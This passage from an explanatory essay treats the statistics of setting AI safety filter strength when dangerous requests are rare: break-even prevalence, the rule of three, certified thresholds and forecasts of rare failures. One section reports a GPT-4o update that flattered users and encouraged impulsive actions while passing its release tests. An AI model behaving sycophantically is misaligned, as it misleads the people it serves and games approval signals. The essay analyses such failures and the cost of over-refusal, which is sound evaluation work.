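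Multiplying a test's error rate by the prevalence of its subject doesn't give a reliable production rate either. For psychosis and mania, 8% of 0.01% would be 0.8 bad replies per 100,000. Williams and colleagues later measured 5.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, in a category that covers replies reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The model, the definition and the users were all different, so the gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong. But an estimate made by multiplying could easily be several times too high or too low.

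The judgements themselves are uncertain too. When clinicians rated responses for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Checking the cost to ordinary chats

OpenAI strengthened these safeguards again in May 2026 and tested them on both difficult conversations and everyday chats. The update included *safety summaries*, short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. A request that looks harmless by itself can mean something different after such signs.

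OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports more safe responses on difficult simulated conversations. When the risk emerged within one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When it emerged across several conversations, the default model improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so readers can't tell how many failures remained.

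To check whether the summaries made ordinary answers worse, OpenAI compared everyday chats with and without them. Users had no meaningful preference between the responses, which is good evidence that the summaries do no noticeable harm to ordinary answers. But the comparison could miss problems that affect few people. Someone who once mentioned suicidal thoughts and now asks a harmless question about medicines would rarely appear in a sample of everyday chats. Testing for over-caution in such cases requires harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, like those in XSTest. Mistakes in the summaries, which scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, could add to these problems.

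Independent tests also suggest that the hardest cases lie between everyday chats and clear emergencies. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI systems. To make the simulations more realistic, it used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut ones, such as creative writing and role-play about suicide. A challenge set of only obvious emergencies would not have revealed that weakness.

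### A flattering model that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why its tests did not detect this.

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was "slightly off", but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to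 approve releases measured it.

OpenAI weighed the good scores against the testers' unease and released the model. After two days of monitoring, it concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

More ordinary traffic would not have solved this problem. Some of the real conversations in the A/B test probably contained the behaviour, but the test measured approval and usage, which flattery can raise. A larger test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Training had a similar weakness. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term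 feedback.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy. It also said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the evidence is testers' impressions and A/B tests look good. A dedicated test could have used ordinary conversations, challenging ones or both, as long as the grader looked for flattery.

Searching real conversations can also reveal unexpected failures, but which ones it finds depends on the signal used. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. The method found some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed, but it would probably be poor at finding flattery that leaves people happier.

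### How often a failure happens, and what happens when danger arrives

OpenAI now publishes both kinds of result for the same model, and they can show different changes. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the new models performed about as well as earlier ones on the challenge set, except on gore. The simulation, which covered only GPT-5.6 Sol, forecast statistically significant changes in two other categories. Disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health would fall by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The statistical test was lenient, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

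OpenAI decided that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk, because the rate would remain low. A challenge set could not have supported that argument, since it doesn't show how often the difficult requests occur. If a failure is common enough to be counted, ordinary traffic shows how often the situation arises multiplied by how often the model then fails. This corresponds to π times the miss rate in the expected-loss formula.

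A challenge set estimates how often the system fails on difficult cases. The estimate depends on which cases the developer included, but it can be fairly precise even if such a case comes up once in ten million conversations. At that rate, a replay of a million conversations would probably show no failures at any safeguard strength, so only the challenge set could show whether a stronger setting prevents more harm. The developer would still have to weight its result by how common such cases are.

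## Choosing a strength when rare cases are few or absent

A developer sometimes has to choose a strength using validation data with few or no rare cases. The data can still rule out some strengths, but the choice among the rest depends on the selection rule and on assumptions the developer has to supply.

### What zero events show

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so when no failures are seen, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For example, a developer who finds no dangerous requests among 1,000 can be fairly confident that π is below 0.3%.

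The rule assumes that cases are independent. In the *PRISM* experiments, two Qwen models each made no relevant tool calls in 340 validation responses, so Bonás and colleagues set the strength for reducing unsafe calls to zero. If the responses were independent, the upper bound on the rate of such calls would be 0.9%. But they came from only 17 scenarios, and the bound for 17 independent cases is about 16%. (This is the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because 3/n is a little too high with so few cases.) Some scenarios were also closely related. They fall into 12 families, and the bound for 12 independent cases is 22%. On the final test, the models' rates of unsafe actions were 2.4% and 1.0%, which are above the 0.9% bound but well below the other two.

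Resampling can't make up for missing rare cases. Bonás and colleagues measure uncertainty by repeatedly drawing scenario families at random from their results. If every family has a count of zero, every draw does too, and the interval runs from zero to zero. They warn that such intervals "do not imply zero risk".

The rule of three also applies to misses. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at the lowest score among 100 known harmful texts, so that the filter misses none of them. The filter could still miss as many as 3% of new harmful texts from the same source, because at that miss rate there is about a 5% chance that a sample of 100 would contain no misses. The threshold also depends on a single text, so one harmless text mislabelled as harmful could score low enough to make the filter block a large share of harmless texts.

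### Caps, floors and assumed prevalence

In the refusal filter example, strength 1 wrongly refuses 0.2% of ordinary requests and prevents 60% of the harm. Strength 2 refuses 1% and prevents 90%. The table shows what several rules would select if the developer knew these rates.

| Rule | What the developer needs to know | Selected strength |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest setting that refuses at most 1% of ordinary requests | False-positive rates | 2 |
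| Strongest setting that refuses at most 0.5% | False-positive rates | 1 |
| Cheapest setting that prevents at least 80% of the harm | Harm prevented, false-positive rates | 2 |
| Cheapest setting that prevents at least 50% | Harm prevented, false-positive rates | 1 |
| Lowest expected loss if π is 1 in 2,000 | Both, plus π and L | 2 |
| Lowest expected loss if π is 1 in 10,000 | Both, plus π and L | 1 |
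| No change until more data arrive | Nothing | The current one |

A developer can apply a cap on false positives among ordinary requests using only a typical sample. But the cap ignores how much harm the safeguard prevents. With a 1% cap, the developer would choose strength 2 even if it prevented no more harm than strength 1. A setting close to the cap can also fail by chance. In a sample of 1,000 ordinary requests, strength 2 would exceed the 1% cap about 42% of the time.

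A cap on the share of harmless prompts refused is more useful for comparing designs. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) applies the same cap to a filter that screens only prompts and to a version that also reviews some responses. The extra review helped only slightly on the evaluation set and not consistently on held-out data, so a well-tuned prompt filter may be the better choice where simplicity matters.

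Checking a safety floor requires a sample of dangerous requests but not their prevalence. Even 20 requests are fairly informative here, since strength 2 has a 96% chance of blocking at least 16 of them, which meets an 80% floor, while strength 1 has a 5% chance. But the result depends on which requests the developer collects. In the Jev study, prompts from AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, received much higher harmfulness scores than XSTest's unsafe prompts, so a threshold that meets a floor on AdvBench may fail it on XSTest's unsafe prompts.

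A floor also does not account for how rare dangerous requests are. If only one request in a million were dangerous, an 80% floor would still select strength 2, and the expected loss would be about 100 times as high as with no filter.

### Break-even prevalence

To minimise the expected loss without knowing π, a developer can work out where the best choice changes. Strength 1 beats no filter if the extra harm it prevents outweighs its false refusals:

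0.6 × 100 × π > 0.002 × (1 − π), which holds if π is above about 1 in 30,000

Strength 2 prevents another 30% of the harm and refuses another 0.8% of ordinary requests, so it beats strength 1 if:

0.3 × 100 × π > 0.008 × (1 − π), which holds if π is above about 1 in 3,750

Strength 2 is therefore best above 1 in 3,750, strength 1 between 1 in 3,750 and 1 in 30,000, and strength 0 below 1 in 30,000. Strength 3, which refuses 4% of ordinary requests and prevents 97% of the harm, would be best above about 1 in 230 if it were available.

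By the rule of three, a typical sample of 1,000 with no dangerous requests puts π below 1 in 330, which rules out strength 3 but not the other three. Ruling out strength 2 would take about 11,250 requests with none dangerous, and ruling out strength 1 would take about 90,000.

These figures assume that a missed dangerous request is as bad as 100 false refusals. A developer who is also unsure about that can state the break-even points in terms of the product π × L. Strength 1 is worth having if the dangerous requests in every 1,000 would, if unblocked, do at least as much harm as 3.3 false refusals. Strength 2 becomes best when that harm reaches 27 false refusals, and strength 3 when it reaches about 430.

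A developer who is unsure about π should use its average, because the expected loss rises in proportion to π. If π is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, its average is about 1 in 2,000, which favours strength 2. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 1 in 10,000, would favour strength 1, but it gives too little weight to the higher possibility, where a mistake causes much more loss.

### Selection with a statistical guarantee

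None of these rules limits the chance that luck in the validation set makes a bad setting look acceptable. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, proposed a method that does. For a safety floor, it works as follows:

1. The developer sets a limit α on the risk, such as a 20% miss rate, and an acceptable chance δ of certifying a setting that breaks the limit, such as 10%.
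2. For each candidate, the developer starts from the assumption that its risk is above α and calculates a p-value, which is an upper limit on the chance of getting results this good if that were true.
3. The developer certifies every candidate whose p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates. This is the Bonferroni correction, which allows for the extra chances of error when testing several settings.
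4. The developer picks any certified setting, for example the one with the fewest false refusals. If there is none, the method abstains.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting has a true risk of at most α. The guarantee holds for any model and any number of cases, provided the cases are independent draws from one distribution. It also covers the final choice, even if the developer uses the same data to make it.

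This protection requires more cases. With three strengths and 20 dangerous requests, the developer can certify a miss rate below 20% only for a setting that misses none of them. Strength 2 misses 10% on average, which is well within the limit, but it has only a 12% chance of passing. With 130 requests, the chance is about 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe *fixed sequence testing*, in which the developer tests settings in an order decided beforehand and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ. If the developer starts with strength 2, its chance of passing rises to 39% with 20 requests and 96% with 130.

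A strict limit on the miss rate requires many more cases. To certify a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs at least 299 dangerous requests with no misses.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, applied the method to filters built by instructing a general-purpose language model to allow or block each input. Such a filter may have no score on which to set a threshold, so they chose among written instructions. They generated 20 versions, tried to certify each on malicious examples, and kept the certified version that let through the most harmless inputs. In four of 12 tests on attacks that try to hijack a model's instructions, they could certify none of the 20. A second procedure, which rewrites the instructions in response to test results, produced a certified version in all 12. Every filter that either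 procedure certified kept its miss rate within the limit on new test data.

A certificate limits misses but not false refusals. With a 10% limit on misses, one filter from the second procedure missed only 2% of attacks but blocked 42% of harmless inputs. For the same task, the first procedure found a certified filter that missed 6% of attacks and blocked 16% of harmless inputs. The limits that Jawad and colleagues tested, 10% to 30%, are much too loose for a filter meant to prevent a catastrophe. The guarantee also covers only single attempts, while a real attacker can keep trying. When they tested some filters against up to 100 attempts per attack, a few failed badly, though their strictest certified filter still missed at most 7%.

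### Why a guarantee on typical data says little

Jawad and colleagues tested on attacks, so their certificates apply to attacks. With a typical sample of requests, Learn then Test gives an equally valid guarantee, but it is about the average over all requests and hardly constrains what happens in rare cases.

Suppose the developer limits the share of all requests that are dangerous and get through to 0.1%. If the proportion of requests that are dangerous, π, is 1 in 2,000, this share is at most 0.05% even with no filter, so a certificate for strength 0 would be correct but useless. A limit of α on the share limits the miss rate only to α/π, which here is 200%. To keep the miss rate below 20%, the developer would have to set α at 0.01%. Certifying that limit with 95% confidence takes at least 30,000 typical requests, even if no dangerous request gets through, whereas testing the miss rate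 directly can take as few as 14 dangerous requests.

Later methods extend Learn then Test, but they don't remove this problem. One extension lets the developer limit a quantity other than the average. *From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh, 2025) gives the example of a wireless network that has to keep delays below 10 milliseconds. A limit on the average delay would let a few users wait much longer, so the developer can instead require a delay below 10 milliseconds for at least 90% of users.

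*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) limits the average harm in the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%, which gives severe answers more weight than an ordinary average does. But the worst 1% of a typical sample of 1,000 is ten cases, and if the sample has no dangerous requests, those ten are the worst of the ordinary ones. The guarantee in *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which also covers the worst share of outcomes, requires exchangeable cases, meaning that their order carries no information. Attackers who learn from earlier failures break this condition.

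Other extensions reduce the amount of testing or human labelling needed. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) describes an adaptive version that tests in rounds, drops poor settings early and can stop at any time. It measures evidence like a gambler's winnings. If someone keeps getting richer by betting on a roulette wheel, the wheel probably isn't fair. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) also covers methods that combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. In its simulation of a wireless network, with an automatic judge built to be fairly accurate, this approach certified 94% of the reliable settings using 80 labelled cases, compared with 59% using labels alone.

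These methods help a developer who has rare cases but can't label or test many of them. Farzaneh and Simeone list changes in the data as an open problem, because all the guarantees they present assume that the calibration data come from the distribution the system will face. A typical sample can meet that assumption and still contain no dangerous requests.

### The price of abstaining

A rule that abstains until the evidence is strong makes few unsafe choices, but it delays good ones. Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, measured both effects in a simulated ride-hailing service based on 3.1 million New York trips. The service pays drivers extra to work in some zones, which can draw them away from neighbouring ones. A guardrail limits how many trips the 46 zones with the longest waits may lose.

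Their method estimates each plan's effect on the protected zones, subtracts allowances for chance and for bias in the estimate, and adopts the plan with the largest gain among those that still pass. If none passes, the service changes nothing. In the scenario where only the protected zones could lose trips to their neighbours, the method, using six months of data, chose an unsafe plan in 2 of 3,571 selections (0.06%). A rule that used the estimates without these allowances chose an unsafe plan in 16% of its selections.

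The cautious method abstained in about a quarter of runs. If those runs count as zero gain, it gained 176 trips per half hour on average, or 54% of what the best safe plan on the list would have gained. The face-value rule gained 307. By this measure, the caution is worthwhile only if an unsafe plan does extra harm equivalent to losing about 840 trips per half hour, beyond the lost trips already counted. That is about a quarter of the 3,279 trips per half hour in all the protected zones combined. A service might still accept the smaller gain if it regards the guardrail as a matter of fairness that extra trips elsewhere can't make up for.

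The price falls as data accumulate. With one month of data, the method abstained in 76% of runs.

| Data | Runs in which the method abstained | Average gain (trips per half hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 51% | 87 |
| Six months | 26% | 176 |
| One year | 12% | 225 |
| Two years | 4% | 259 |

Better candidate plans also helped. When Kim and colleagues drew them up with a more detailed model, few were unsafe, and the method abstained in only 0.3% of runs. But the protection depends on modeling correctly how zones affect one another. In a test where losses followed trip flows that the method didn't model, 56% of its selections were unsafe.

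In this simulation, abstaining is always safe because the service keeps its current policy, which breaks no guardrail. A safety filter may have no safe default. Waiting for data with the refusal filter off does extra harm equal to about 35,000 false refusals per million requests, compared with running it at strength 2. Waiting adds none of this harm if the filter is already running at strength 2. A developer who plans to abstain should therefore first decide which setting to keep while waiting.

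### Extrapolating from near-misses

Rare failures may leave traces in more common cases. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous question 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks safe in a single test, but the question is a near-miss because repeating it in the same words will sometimes get an answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues use such near-misses to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test.

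One forecasting method starts with the probability p that a given query produces the harmful behaviour, called the query's *elicitation probability*. It converts p to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest-scoring queries in the test. It then fits a straight line to a graph of these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a much larger set.

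For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has one chance in a million (10⁶) of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the worst query in 10,000 would get a harmful answer about 0.2% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

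Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated queries for each. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

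Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a key word, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, which makes the graph a straight line. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A new kind of jailbreak could violate both assumptions, because it may work far better than anything on the line. With only ten points to fit, one unusual query can also tilt the line considerably.

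A developer could make such a forecast at each strength and compare the results, though Jones and colleagues did not test this use. A tenfold error would often change the choice. In the refusal example, strength 1 is best over only an eightfold range of π.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates small probabilities without extrapolating. The method steers a model's activations to make an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and reweights them by how likely the original model was to give them. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one such answer. But the method estimates how often the model fails on a given prompt, so the developer still has to know which prompts the model will receive. *Training Agents to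 Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model so that a small set of tasks predicts its worst failures. Making failures easier to predict would help the developer choose a strength, even if the failures became no rarer.

### The objection from unlimited caution

If missing cases don't count as evidence of safety, someone can always defend a stronger safeguard by describing a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Suppose the catastrophe would be as bad as a billion false refusals. Strength 3 then beats strength 2 if more than one request in 2.3 billion would cause it. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate would take about seven billion requests without a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, refusing every request is best if more than one in 31 million would cause the catastrophe. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can meet any limit on harm by refusing to answer anything, and that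 caution beyond the chosen limit has needless downsides.

The same reasoning can justify removing the safeguard. A false refusal could stop an engineer from repairing a hospital's computers during an attack, or a doctor from recognising an unfamiliar poison. If a catastrophe counts merely because it is possible, these harms count too, and they favour a weaker filter. To choose between a stronger and a weaker filter, a developer needs some reason to think one kind of harm is more likely, such as a successful red-team attack, a near-miss or a plausible account of how the harm would happen.

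But the objection doesn't justify ignoring unseen harms, which in the original example usually leads the developer to leave a worthwhile filter off.

### Break-even points, caps and reviews

One reply is to require anyone who proposes a strength to state the prevalence and severity at which it becomes the best choice. Some of these claims can be tested. If someone defends strength 2 by saying that π is above 1 in 3,750, finding no dangerous requests in a random sample of 11,250 would count heavily against that claim. A claim about one request in 2.3 billion can't be tested this way, but stating it still helps because others can check what else it implies. For example, someone might defend strength 3 by supposing that one request in ten million causes a catastrophe as bad as a billion false refusals. On those figures the best policy is to refuse everything, so anyone who rejects that conclusion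 has to revise the figures. People can still work backwards to figures that suit them, and it may be impossible to show that the revised figures are wrong.

A cost cap limits the damage that a bad estimate can do. A 1% cap rules out strength 3, however severe a catastrophe someone imagines. The cap will sometimes exclude the right choice. If one request in 100 were dangerous and each were as bad as 100 false refusals, strength 3 would be better than strength 2, with a loss of 0.07 rather than 0.11. But a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten dangerous requests, so the developer would have good evidence for raising the cap.

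A cap is harder to justify when a harm is both extremely rare and extremely severe, because evidence of the risk may never appear before the harm does. A 1% cap on blocking in each subject would have prevented Anthropic from blocking almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. Whether the cap would have been a mistake depends on a risk that can't be measured from ordinary traffic.

Scheduled reviews keep a cautious setting from becoming permanent by default. A developer could start the refusal filter at strength 2 and commit in advance to lowering it to strength 1 if the first 11,250 randomly sampled requests include no dangerous ones, and to turning it off if the first 90,000 include none. If π were 1 in 2,000, the chance of wrongly weakening the filter at the first review would be about 0.4%. The developer must not restart the count after finding a dangerous request, because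 with enough attempts a clean run will eventually occur by luck. Reviewers also have to check the sampled requests for danger themselves instead of relying on the filter's flags.

Even a clean count of dangerous requests may not predict how many will arrive after the developer weakens a filter, because people who know the filter is running may not bother to send them until then. The developer should therefore decide before weakening the filter what evidence would lead it to restore the old setting, and keep sampling afterward. For harms too rare to count, the developer can review other evidence, such as whether new red-team attacks have succeeded, near-misses have become more frequent, or a new model can give more dangerous help than the one it chose the setting for.
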